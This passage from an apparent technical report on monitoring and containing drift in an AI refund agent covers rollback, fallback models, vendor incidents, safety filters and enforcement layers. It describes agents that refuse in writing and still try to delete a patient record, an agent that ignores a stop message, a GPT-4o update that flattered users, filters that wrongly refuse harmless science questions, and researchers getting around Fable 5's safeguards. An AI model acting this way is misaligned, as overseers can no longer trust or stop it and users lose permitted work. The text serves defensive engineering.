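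### Actions that take effect together

Another approach is to delay actions that can't be undone until the rest of the task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) groups an agent's actions into a transaction, which either takes effect as a whole or is undone as far as possible. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. The bookings go through immediately because Atomix can cancel them, perhaps for a fee. Atomix queues the email and notifies the agent. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the other bookings and discards the email.

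In simulated retail tasks where each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) without leaving duplicates or half-finished work. Most alternatives completed 0–7%. However, a simpler method that restores a saved checkpoint and replays the steps completed 16, so this result is no reason to prefer Atomix for ordinary faults. Its advantage is with irreversible actions: in a separate test, it released all 500 valid emails and none of the 500 invalid ones, though this requires someone to have labelled the email tool as irreversible. *Cordon* (2026), a similar design, also holds outside actions until the end, and it guarantees rollback only for local state that it can recover.

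Drift often doesn't cause a transaction to abort. When a drifted agent approves a bad refund, every tool call works and the transaction completes normally. STRATUS, a system that *POLAR* (2026) describes, comes closer to what the shop needs because it uses a severity score to decide whether to keep or undo a group of actions. But the shop's drift score covers hundreds of refunds, so the refunds would have to wait until the monitor had seen enough of them.

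This may be practical. Suppose the gateway held every refund for two hours before sending it to the payment service. If the rate rose to 3% at the start of a window, the single-window rule would have an 88.5% chance of firing after 72 minutes, while every refund since the drift began was still in the queue. The queue would contain 833 refunds, about 19 of them bad, and seven clerks could check them all in a day. The two-window rule would need a four-hour hold to do about as well, but would trigger a check by mistake only once in 289 days. Customers who already wait days for a bank transfer might not notice the delay.

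### When the usual model fails

If a rollback won't help, the shop needs somewhere else to send its requests. techtrenches.dev describes three failures that call for a fallback: the model's endpoint returns errors, its answers get worse, or somebody withdraws access to it.

Errors are the easiest to handle because the gateway can detect them. On 16 July 2026, requests to Claude Fable 5 in Copilot failed at an elevated rate for four and a half hours. According to GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026), the cause was a fault at the model provider, and users could avoid it by choosing another model or letting Copilot choose. The error rate averaged 1.4% but peaked at 30.85%, so a rule based on an average over a long period could have missed the peak.

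The fallback model also has to be unaffected by the fault. An incident on 25 October affected five Anthropic models at once, and techtrenches.dev points out that a gateway falling back from Opus to Sonnet to Haiku on the same service would get one error after another. Switching to another vendor is safer but not guaranteed to work, since ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages on 3 September.

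AWS warns that when Fable 5's safety filters block a request, the reply carries HTTP 200, the standard success code, and a field that marks it as a refusal. A gateway that checks only for error codes would treat the refusal as a completed request, so it has to read that field and have another model ready. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as valid fallbacks under a scheme that gives credits for refused requests.

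Worse answers are harder to detect because every request appears to succeed. According to techtrenches.dev, a routing bug at Anthropic in 2025 sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. At its worst, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests on Anthropic's own platform, but only 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock. A customer could have avoided most of the damage by switching to another host for the same model, but only after noticing that the answers had got worse.

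The shop might use a second vendor's model to check the first and treat disagreement as a warning, but this would miss mistakes the models share. The blog cites a study of more than 350 models in which, on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. The blog also found no published case of a company using disagreement as a live alarm and reporting how often the alarm was false. For refunds, replaying the shop's 500 test cases is a better trigger.

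The shop should test the fallback model on the same cases. If the fallback breaks the refund policy 2% of the time, switching to it would prevent 100 bad refunds a day when the first model has drifted to 3%, but would add 100 a day when the alarm is false and the first model is still at 1%.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Users can also lose access to a model that is working normally. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government, citing national security, ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models for every customer. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

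The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model's behaviour hadn't changed, so this was not a drift event, and no drift monitor triggered the withdrawal.

For a customer, though, the effect was the same as an emergency shutdown without warning. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 throughout Copilot the same day. Moving to another host wouldn't have helped, because Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to an AWS notice reproduced in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026).

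techtrenches.dev concludes that the only defence is a second model family that has already passed the customer's tests. In this case, less would have been enough, because Anthropic's other models stayed available and a customer could have switched to Opus 4.8. A second family would be necessary if a vendor lost all its models at once. It also costs money every month, because the customer has to maintain two sets of prompts, run every test twice and pay for another contract. A shop that can manage with clerks for a few days may reasonably decide against it.

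Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days, with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards before the return. The new filter also blocks more harmless coding requests, and Anthropic's own service sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A company that had approved Fable 5 in June would therefore need to test it again in July, because a different model would now answer some of the company's requests.

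### Lifting a restriction

After every intervention, the shop faces a similar decision about when to restore the agent's permissions. Using the original threshold is risky. Suppose a repair has only half worked, and the agent now breaks policy 2% of the time. It would have a 58% chance of staying at or below the 2% threshold in a window of 500 proposals, and a 34% chance of doing so twice in a row. If it did, the shop would restore its permissions, and the alarm would soon fire again.

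A separate, stricter threshold for resetting makes this less likely. If the shop required two windows in a row with at most seven violations (1.4%) each, the half-repaired agent would pass its first two windows only 5% of the time. A healthy agent would pass 75% of the time and could try again if it failed.

An agent in quarantine produces no live results to judge, so the shop also needs trial traffic. After a pause, the gateway lets a few requests through and, depending on the results, either restores full service or cuts the agent off again. Engineers call this a circuit breaker. The shop could start with 500 requests a day and have a team of five clerks approve each refund before it goes out. Testing two windows would then take two days.

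Fareed gives more detailed conditions in a design for speculative execution, in which software guesses the result of one step of a task so that it can start the next step early. A wrong guess wastes money, so the software stops guessing when its success rate drifts. Fareed bars the method from steps that immediately send emails or charge cards, because rerunning them can't undo the first attempt.

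| Trigger | Automatic response | When the response ends |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate over 100 trials drops more than 20% against the previous 500 | Guess less readily | After an hour |
| Cautious estimate of the success rate stays below break-even | Stop guessing at that step | After a fresh run in shadow mode |
| Too many wrong results accepted | Stop guessing at that step and alert an engineer | No condition given |
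| Monthly cost limit reached | Use the most cost-conscious setting everywhere | At the next billing cycle |
| New model version | Return to shadow mode | After 24 hours, with fresh checks on the logs |
| Estimates of output length become unreliable | Stop guessing at that step | When the variation falls below the threshold |

The fresh run in shadow mode is the best approach for the refund agent, because it requires new evidence without exposing customers to the results. The response that ends after an hour suits only a mild restriction, since the hour can pass without anyone fixing the problem. The last rule uses the same threshold for stopping and restarting, so it could switch on and off repeatedly. Fareed tested the method's equations on synthetic data but did not test these triggers.

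The numbers also need to change with the task. Fareed's default shadow run lasts at least 100 trials, which may be enough to judge a guess that succeeds about half the time. A healthy agent averages one violation in 100 proposals, but an agent that breaks policy 3% of the time has a 19% chance of making no more than one. The shop would therefore need at least the two windows of 500.

When the agent passes, the shop also has to remove the temporary limits it added during the incident. AWS says configuration drift can come from filter settings changed in an emergency and from overrides that nobody reversed. If the shop left the £100 refund cap in place by accident, clerks would keep checking 1,000 refunds a day even though the agent no longer needed the cap.

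## What the model vendor can detect and do

The shop can hold refunds, restore an old prompt or switch to another model. Only the vendor can retrain the model the shop rents, fix the software that runs it, change the filters on the vendor's own servers or roll back a release for every customer at once. The vendor can also suspend a customer's account.

The vendor can detect faults that are too thinly spread for any one customer to notice. Suppose a routing error sends 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, and the model breaks the refund policy on 10% of those requests instead of 1%. The shop would pay about seven more bad refunds a day, and its overall violation rate would rise from 1% to 1.07%. That rise is smaller than the normal day-to-day variation, so the shop would need more than two weeks of records to detect it. The vendor knows which server handled each request, so it could detect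 the difference by comparing about a hundred misrouted requests with the rest.

But to make that comparison, the vendor would have to know which refunds broke the shop's policy. It usually has to rely instead on measures that suit all its customers, such as benchmark scores, user ratings and refusal rates. If the shop has a second vendor's model check each proposal, the first vendor never learns which ones failed. The first vendor's tests may also miss what a host adds to the model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own interface does not.

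### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched early usage and user feedback for two days and by Sunday could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its system prompt, which quickly removed much of the problem. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

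Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the trial users. VentureBeat (2025) reports that OpenAI reversed the update after widespread complaints.

An automatic rollback would probably not have helped. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers, and usage. Users liked the new version, so a rule that reversed any release with worse ratings would not have reversed it. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings OpenAI used to approve the model had also become part of its training reward, and the company's early assessment was that this had made the model more agreeable. In its first post on the incident, quoted by Willison (2025), OpenAI conceded that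 it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

### Three serving faults at Anthropic

In August 2025, Anthropic's models got worse because of faults in the serving system, while the weights stayed the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the first fault to 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August made this routing error much worse. The second fault, on 25 August, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came on 26 August, when engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next token and exposed a compiler bug that sometimes dropped the most likely token.

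Users had started complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback and didn't investigate until late in the month. Engineers reversed the change that caused the stray characters on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September. They reversed the token change for Claude Haiku 3.5 the same day, and for Opus 3 on 12 September after noticing more user reports. They also reversed it for Sonnet 4, although they had never reproduced the fault there. This was sensible because a needless reversal does little harm when the earlier code is known to work.

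Anthropic had tried its changes on small groups first and run its usual benchmarks. The benchmarks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users hadn't submitted as feedback. A vendor can therefore depend on complaints to find out what is wrong, even though it handles all its customers' traffic.

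The average also understated the harm. Once the system sent a request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-up requests there too, so a few users got one poor answer after another. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message misrouted.

Anthropic's public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the problem as resolved on 17 September. The postmortem states that the routing fix had fully reached Amazon Bedrock by 18 September. A shop should therefore run its own tests before lifting a restriction, even after the vendor announces a fix.

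### The decline in Claude Code

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a deliberate change that preceded the bug and the short-reply instruction that affected Claude Code in spring 2026. On 4 March, the company lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits sometimes made the program look frozen. In its tests, medium effort gave slightly worse answers much faster. Users complained that Claude Code had become less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change. A more accurate monitor wouldn't have resolved the dispute, because Anthropic had judged the loss of quality acceptable and many of its customers disagreed.

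The bug that erased Claude's earlier reasoning got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated change to the display suppressed it in most sessions, so engineers missed it even when they tested the public version. They needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given the surrounding code, but Opus 4.6 didn't.

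Anthropic credits users who sent feedback or posted examples that engineers could reproduce. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude Code had shifted from researching a problem before editing to editing straight away. According to InfoQ, Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all her claims, but the symptoms match closely. Her audit shows that someone with no access to the model can detect drift from records of an agent's actions.

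The table compares how long each fault lasted before the vendor reversed or fixed it.

| Fault | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | About 29 April | 5 |
| Misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Dropped tokens in Haiku 3.5 | 26 August 2025 | 4 September | 9 |
| Lower reasoning effort | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
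| Erased reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Instruction to keep replies short | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

User feedback contributed to all three investigations, and people decided to reverse each change. Neither company describes an automatic rollback. The median fault lasted nine days. If a fault of that length raised the shop's rate of bad refunds to 3%, the shop would pay 1,800 extra bad refunds, worth £72,000. The shop's own single-window rule, by contrast, would detect the change in 81 minutes on average. The list probably leaves out faults that the vendors caught early, because they have less reason to publish accounts of those.

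### Filters that refuse or reroute requests

Vendors run automatic responses mainly to stop dangerous uses of their models. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, and an Opus model may answer flagged requests instead. On Opus 5 and 5.5, Anthropic either sends riskier requests to a less capable model or leaves them unanswered, and it also considers how much it trusts the account.

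OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose which requests a slower model, called Safety Reasoner, should examine. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on processor design that reviews these systems, Safety Reasoner sometimes runs separately from the reply to avoid delaying it. The user may therefore receive the reply before the check is finished. Safety Reasoner also can't correct the classifiers' mistake if they never send it the request. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI added monitoring for misaligned behaviour whenever customers use the model with tools, which takes significant computing power.

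None of these filters would catch a refund for a worn coat, because it looks like ordinary customer service. But a stricter filter may send more of the shop's requests to a different model, so the shop should record which model answered each request.

It can do this only if the vendor reveals the switch. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it hid the safeguards that restricted the model's use in developing other advanced language models. It soon apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible, although users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. In a statement quoted by Willison, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly. That security argument is reasonable, but hidden safeguards leave customers unable to explain changes in the model's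 behaviour. Anthropic said its interface would now return a reason for each refusal.

### How often the filters are wrong

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an Anthropic system in which one classifier checks what users write and another checks what the model answers. According to *Exstill*, the system cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power. A later version refused 0.05% of harmless requests over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic.

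Customers in some fields see far more refusals. The 2025 classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The overall rate could still be 0.05% if one request in a thousand resembled the GPQA questions and the classifiers wrongly refused 0.024% of the others. At that overall rate, the shop would lose about five requests a day, while a chemistry laboratory with requests like the GPQA questions could lose about a quarter of them.

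Tests of newer models show the same pattern. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93.18% on a difficult subset of GPQA when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 refused. Counting refusals as failures lowered the score to 55.56%, so Fable 5 must have refused at least 37% of the questions. Its overall score across the testing company's benchmarks fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

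*BioFirewall* (2026) measured how often models refused biological sequences, some from toxins and others harmless. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% of the harmless ones, while Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6%. The results don't separate refusals by a filter from refusals by the model itself, but a laboratory switching from one model to the other would have to deal with both kinds.

### Testing a model from outside

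A customer can check for itself whether a model has changed under the same name. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026, using an identifier that Anthropic documents as fixed. At the low reasoning setting, the model's written reasoning fell from 279 characters to none. With reasoning switched off, the effect of option order roughly halved, while another measure of bias stayed at exactly −0.273. The model also began refusing two questions about veterinary care. A test that tracked only the stable measure would have missed these changes. Anthropic's documentation allows for "minor differences" caused by the serving system, but the paper could not establish what had changed.

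Evidence from other models is thinner. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But OpenAI can point the same model name at a new version, so the two tests may have used different versions. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a dated version of GPT-4o, which shouldn't change. A score for how strongly the model influenced another agent's preferences averaged 1.176 in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. The researchers conclude that OpenAI silently updated the model, which is possible, but a fault in their software could also have produced eight identical zeros.

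A customer should first measure how much the answers vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites research in which two versions of ChatGPT's models gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions. At the 7% rate, 35 of the shop's 500 test cases would get different answers without any drift.

The cheapest tests ignore the meaning of the answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the letter "x", asks for a single token in reply, and records the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each of the likeliest tokens. After repeating this in two periods, it computes

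S = (1/n) · Σ |āᵢ − b̄ᵢ|

where āᵢ and b̄ᵢ are the average values for token i in the earlier and later periods, and n is the number of tokens. Shuffling the responses between the two periods many times shows how often chance alone would produce an S that large. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks cost $0.14 a year and can detect a single step of further training. The study found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year, ranging from 2.2 at the host Fireworks to none at OpenAI. But only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a large gateway, return the probabilities that the test needs.

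The same research group's *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* avoids this problem with a method called B3IT, which looks for prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely reply. Even at the lowest temperature setting, the model sometimes returns one token and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, so one of the replies stops appearing.

To find such prompts, B3IT sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce different replies. It then samples five of them 50 times each as a baseline and checks each with three new samples. If the two tokens are equally likely, an unchanged model has a 1/4 chance of giving the same reply all three times. This would happen by chance for all five prompts once in 1,024 checks, or about every 43 days with hourly checks. In live use, the researchers counted a change only if it lasted at least four days.

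Researchers monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the company had replaced a model with an entirely different one. That is about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year across the 53 endpoints. The rate is higher than in the other study, but the two studies used different endpoints and rules, so the difference doesn't show that changes have become more common. Hourly checks would cost $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The method failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the researchers couldn't see the model's first token.

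When a host serves a model with open weights, an auditor can compare the host's answers with those of a trusted copy. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) develops such a test and tries it on a host that secretly answers some requests with a compressed version of the model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. This risk matters less for mistakes like those at Anthropic, which nobody was trying to hide from a test.

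The vendor's terms may also restrict testing. Six of the nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample prohibit benchmarking or have rules against building competing products, which could cover it. Anthropic used such a rule in July 2025 to revoke OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A shop that tests its own refund agent is unlikely to lose access this way, but it should read the contract first.

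Neither B3IT nor log-probability tracking can show whether a change matters. The shop could run one of them every hour and, after an alarm, replay its 500 refund cases to see whether the agent now breaks policy more often. It should also replay the cases on a schedule, because the hourly check can miss some changes. A new filter for veterinary questions, for example, wouldn't alter the reply to "x". The replays have to go through the shop's complete agent as well as straight to the vendor's interface. A test of the interface alone would have missed the decline in Claude Code, because only Anthropic's product had changed.

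*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes an automatic gate that blocks a model update until it passes the customer's tests. This works well when the customer chooses when to update. If the vendor has already changed the model silently, the gate can only signal that the customer should send its requests elsewhere.

### How far to rely on the vendor

The vendor should lead the response when a fault affects everybody. OpenAI's change to the system prompt reduced the flattery for all ChatGPT users overnight, and no customer could have found the compiler bug in Anthropic's servers. Some of these responses could safely be automatic. Anthropic now tests for unexpected characters when it deploys new software, and it doesn't need a person's judgment to stop a release that puts Thai into English answers.

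A vendor can't do the same for each customer's own baseline. Suppose 5,000 customers each gave the vendor 500 test cases and asked it to block any update that broke that customer's rules in more than 2% of the cases. If the model normally broke each customer's rules in 1% of cases, as at the shop, an update that changed nothing would fail about 66 customers' tests by chance. More test cases would remove most of those false alarms, but the vendor would still have good reason to release an update that helped most customers and harmed a few, so those few would need their own way to stop the damage.

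The vendor also has its own interests, since it pays for the computing, competes on speed and wants users to like its answers. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load, and its accounts contain no evidence that it did. But its customers can't verify this, and the change to Claude Code's reasoning effort shows that a vendor may willingly give up some quality for speed. Bad publicity puts pressure on vendors to fix faults that millions of people notice, as it did with GPT-4o, but a rise in bad refunds at one shop creates no such pressure.

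Vendors could help more by announcing their changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring vendors to disclose any change to their prompts, filters or routing, and to update their documentation when answers to a fixed set of prompts drift past a threshold. The proposed thresholds are only illustrations, but the technology exists. Replicate, a hosting company, already identifies each deployed model by a hash of its contents, so customers can check whether they are still using the version they tested.

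## Enforcement in the composition layer

A vendor can't keep a separate baseline for every customer, so the shop needs its own way to intervene between the model and the payment. It could do this at four places in the composition layer: the gateway that carries model calls, the dispatcher that runs the agent's tool calls, the agent's memory store, and the service that issues the agent's credentials. One product may combine all four, but each allows different interventions.

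### One refund through four enforcement points

Suppose a customer asks for £80 back on a coat. The agent first checks the memory store for its notes on similar cases. If it wrote bad notes while drifting, the store can withhold them, reject new ones or restore an older copy. The store can't stop the refund, because the agent may reach the same decision without any notes.

The agent then sends the customer's message and the shop's instructions through the gateway to the vendor's model. The gateway can throttle requests, restore an earlier prompt, send the request to another model or withhold the reply. The reply contains the proposed refund, so the gateway could in principle remove the refund too. But *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, the follow-up to Bhardwaj's paper on contracts, notes that software in the gateway's position has to reconstruct the tool call from raw web traffic. If several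 agents run in one process, the software may not be able to tell which one made the call.

Next, the agent passes the call to the dispatcher. The call now has a clear structure, with a tool name, an order number and an amount. The dispatcher can hold it for a clerk, reject it, cap the amount or remove the tool. Some dispatchers run inside the agent's own framework, where they can access more of its state but need a different adapter for each framework. Others sit on the connection between the agent and its tools, where they work with any framework but receive only the calls and their results.

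Finally, the payment service requires a valid key. The credential service can refuse to issue one or, if the payment service supports such narrow keys, it can issue one that works only for this order, for up to £80 and for one minute.

| Enforcement point | What passes through it | What it can do after a breach | What it can't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory store | Notes the agent reads and writes | Withhold notes, refuse new ones, restore a snapshot | A bad refund that doesn't depend on memory |
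| Model gateway | Instructions, messages and replies | Throttle, restore a prompt, switch models, withhold a reply | A retry that the agent's software sends without asking the model |
| Tool dispatcher | Tool calls and their results | Hold, reject or cap a call, remove a tool | A payment the agent makes with its own key |
| Credential service | Requests for keys | Refuse, narrow or revoke a key | A false promise to the customer, which needs no key |

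For refunds, the dispatcher and the credential service matter most. The dispatcher has the details needed to check each refund, and the credential service keeps the agent from bypassing the dispatcher.

Some frameworks let outside software act only after a tool has run. The software can then withhold the result from the agent, which *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* calls a post-action denial. This can keep private data out of a reply, but for a refund it could be worse than doing nothing, because the money would already have been sent and an agent that saw no confirmation might pay again. The shop should check that its dispatcher can refuse a call before the tool runs.

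The monitor and the dispatcher also have to read each refund the same way. In an earlier version of the researchers' software, two adapters arranged the same data differently. A rule about personal data worked when the software was blocking actions but silently evaluated to false when the software was measuring compliance, so one contract produced two compliance rates. A mismatch like this at the shop could set off a false alarm or hide a real breach, even if the agent had not changed.

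### Separate from the agent, the model or the vendor

People who recommend "separate" enforcement may mean any of three things. Enforcement is separate from the agent if it runs where the agent can't alter or skip it. It is separate from the model if its decisions don't depend on the model that may have drifted. It is separate from the vendor if another company, or the customer, controls it.

| Arrangement | Separate from the agent | Separate from the model | Separate from the vendor |
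|---|---|---|---|
| A rule in the agent's own instructions | No | No | No |
| Fixed rules on the model vendor's agent platform | Yes | Yes | No |
| The shop's dispatcher, with another copy of the same model as judge | Yes | No | Partly |
| The shop's dispatcher, with fixed rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third arrangement is only partly independent of the vendor because the shop controls the dispatcher but the vendor can change the judge. A vendor update could shift both the agent and the judge on the same night.

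Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has published a case study of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent. OpenClaw has access to its user's files and messaging apps, long-term memory and third-party add-ons, but limited built-in security controls. IMDA recommends running critical safeguards, including kill switches, on a control plane separate from the agent, where the agent can't tamper with them. A control plane is the part of a system that operators use to manage it. A stop button that only sends the agent a message wouldn't meet this recommendation, because the agent could ignore the message, as the email agent in Yan's example did.

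MLex's *Singapore uses OpenClaw case study to signal AI governance risks* (2026) reports that IMDA developed the study with agencies including GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency. IMDA also advises companies to give each agent its own account instead of letting it use a person's. IMDA calls managed identity for agents "a foundational control layer", as quoted in The Online Citizen's *Singapore warns against unrestricted use of OpenClaw AI agents on sensitive systems* (2026). At the shop, a separate account for the agent would let a manager disable it without locking out a clerk.

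A model vendor's own platform could satisfy the advice on kill switches. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a proposed model for governing AI across a company, lists the parts of several current platforms. Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform includes a gateway, agent identities and policy enforcement. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore includes a gateway, memory, an identity service and a place to run agents, so it covers all four enforcement points in some form.

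A shop that ran Gemini on Google's platform could therefore have enforcement outside the agent, but Google would control the model, the gateway and the agent's identity. On AgentCore, Amazon would supply both the model and the enforcement if the shop chose one of Amazon's models, but not if it chose Claude. Sure describes these features without testing them, so the list doesn't show whether an agent could bypass either gateway.

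Separation from the vendor matters most when the customer and the vendor disagree. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort in March 2026, a customer with its own dispatcher could have tightened its rules the same day without Anthropic's agreement. But the dispatcher wouldn't have kept Fable 5 running in June, when AWS revoked access at Anthropic's request.

### The case for enforcing here

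The argument for separate enforcement in the composition layer is that a drifting component shouldn't evaluate itself, one policy can cover several vendors, and this layer is the last common point before an action takes effect.

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, give some evidence for the premise about self-judgement. They gave seven language models tools for reading files, writing files and running code, then set them four tasks, one of which was to delete a patient's record "just for fun". In a typical failure, the agent refused in writing and called the deletion unethical and illegal, but then read the patient database several times and tried to run code that would remove the record. Several models, including Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, showed similar sequences.

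A monitor that read only the agent's words would have recorded a refusal. Yu and colleagues propose a supervising layer that compares the agent's stated intention with its actions and can force the agent to stop. They tested this layer only by replaying recorded failures, and the models they used are now old. They also counted any tool call in a harmful task as unsafe, even one that only read a file, so their mismatch rates may overstate the danger.

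Self-judgement is also unreliable for detecting drift because an agent that still uses the old 60-day return window will consider its late refunds correct. A separate judge with the same old instructions would make the same mistake, so the check needs both a separate judge and the current policy.

The premise about several vendors is strongest when a limit applies across agents. Suppose the shop adds a second agent, from another vendor, that issues store credit. If each vendor's platform capped payouts at £100 per customer, a customer could collect £200 by asking both agents. A shared dispatcher could count both payouts toward a single limit. Sure argues more broadly that without a shared layer, each application has to handle its own access control, tool permissions and audit records.

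Refund rules carry over from one vendor to another, but drift baselines often don't. A refund without a tracking number is suspicious whichever model proposed it, while the usual reply length or number of tool calls may change as soon as the shop switches models. A shared monitor would therefore still need a separate baseline for each model.

The last premise depends on the agent's tools. Payments, store credit and emails go to different systems, and the dispatcher is the last place where one piece of software can check them all. If the agent can only make payments, the payment service could enforce a cap just as well, and the cap would apply whatever route the agent took. The premise also fails if the agent can bypass the dispatcher, for example with its own payment key or a browser where an employee is already logged in.

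### Keeping the keys away from the agent

*Sovereign Execution Broker* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a way to close those other routes. The broker is a program that holds the credentials for changing a company's cloud systems, while the agents hold none. The company must also configure those systems to reject any change that doesn't come through the broker. The paper proves that an agent then can't make a change without valid approval, but this follows almost directly from the configuration. The hard part in practice is finding and removing every old credential.

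Applied to the shop, the process would start when the agent proposes an £80 refund. A separate approval service would check the proposal and sign a certificate that names the order, the amount, an expiry time and a number that works only once. The agent would present the certificate to the broker, which would check that:

- the signature is genuine and the request matches the certificate
- the certificate is still valid and nobody has used it before
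- the refund policy hasn't changed since the approval
- the facts behind the approval still hold, for example that nobody has already refunded the order
- the payment service or the broker itself can enforce every limit in the certificate

If everything passed, the broker would obtain a temporary credential, send the payment and record the result. (He and Yu also use the word "drift", but for a change in the target system between approval and action.)

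They built a prototype and measured the delay it added on Kubernetes, which manages software containers, and on AWS. The table shows the median delay for each step, in milliseconds, over 5,000 trials.

| Step | Kubernetes | AWS |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the certificate and match the request | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Reserve the one-time number | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Check the current state of the target | 12.1 | 85.3 |
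| Obtain a temporary credential | 12.1 | 46.7 |
| Record the result | 0.55 | 1.42 |
| Total | 28.2 | 136.9 |

Almost all of the delay comes from calls to other services. A customer waiting for a refund wouldn't notice an extra 137 milliseconds, but an agent that made 1,000 changes one after another would take more than two minutes longer. The AWS version has enough capacity for the shop. It handled up to 240 requests a second before Amazon's credential service began to refuse them, and the shop's agent makes about one every nine seconds.

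The broker also gives the shop a quick way to act on a breach. Each certificate carries the current value of a shared counter, and raising the counter cancels every certificate already issued. In tests, the broker was rejecting all cancelled certificates within 5.2 seconds, and within 2.6 seconds on average. The shop's agent proposes fewer than one refund in that time.

However, raising the counter cancels approvals for every agent that uses the broker. It also doesn't stop the refund agent from asking for new ones, so the shop would have to tell the approval service to refuse its requests. Credentials the broker has already obtained can also outlast the cancellation. AWS issues them for at least 15 minutes, so one that leaked just before the cancellation would keep working, though only for the actions it covers.

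The check on the current state can reject valid requests. In a simulated workload, the broker's strictest setting rejected 4.2% of requests because some detail of the target had changed, even if only its description. At the shop, that rate would send 420 refunds a day back for a second approval, so the broker should compare only facts that affect the refund.

He and Yu also ran 1,000 attempts at each of nine kinds of invalid request, such as a reused certificate, and the broker blocked them all. These tests show that the software follows its rules, but not that the rules catch bad refunds. If the approval service accepts a refund for a worn coat, the broker will pay it.

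Any outage of the broker also blocks every change by every agent, because the broker fails closed. If the shop's broker were down for 0.1% of the year, about 3,650 refunds would have to wait. That delay is reasonable for payments, but if a shop also sent harmless order lookups through the broker, an outage would block those too.

### When the gateway is the weak point

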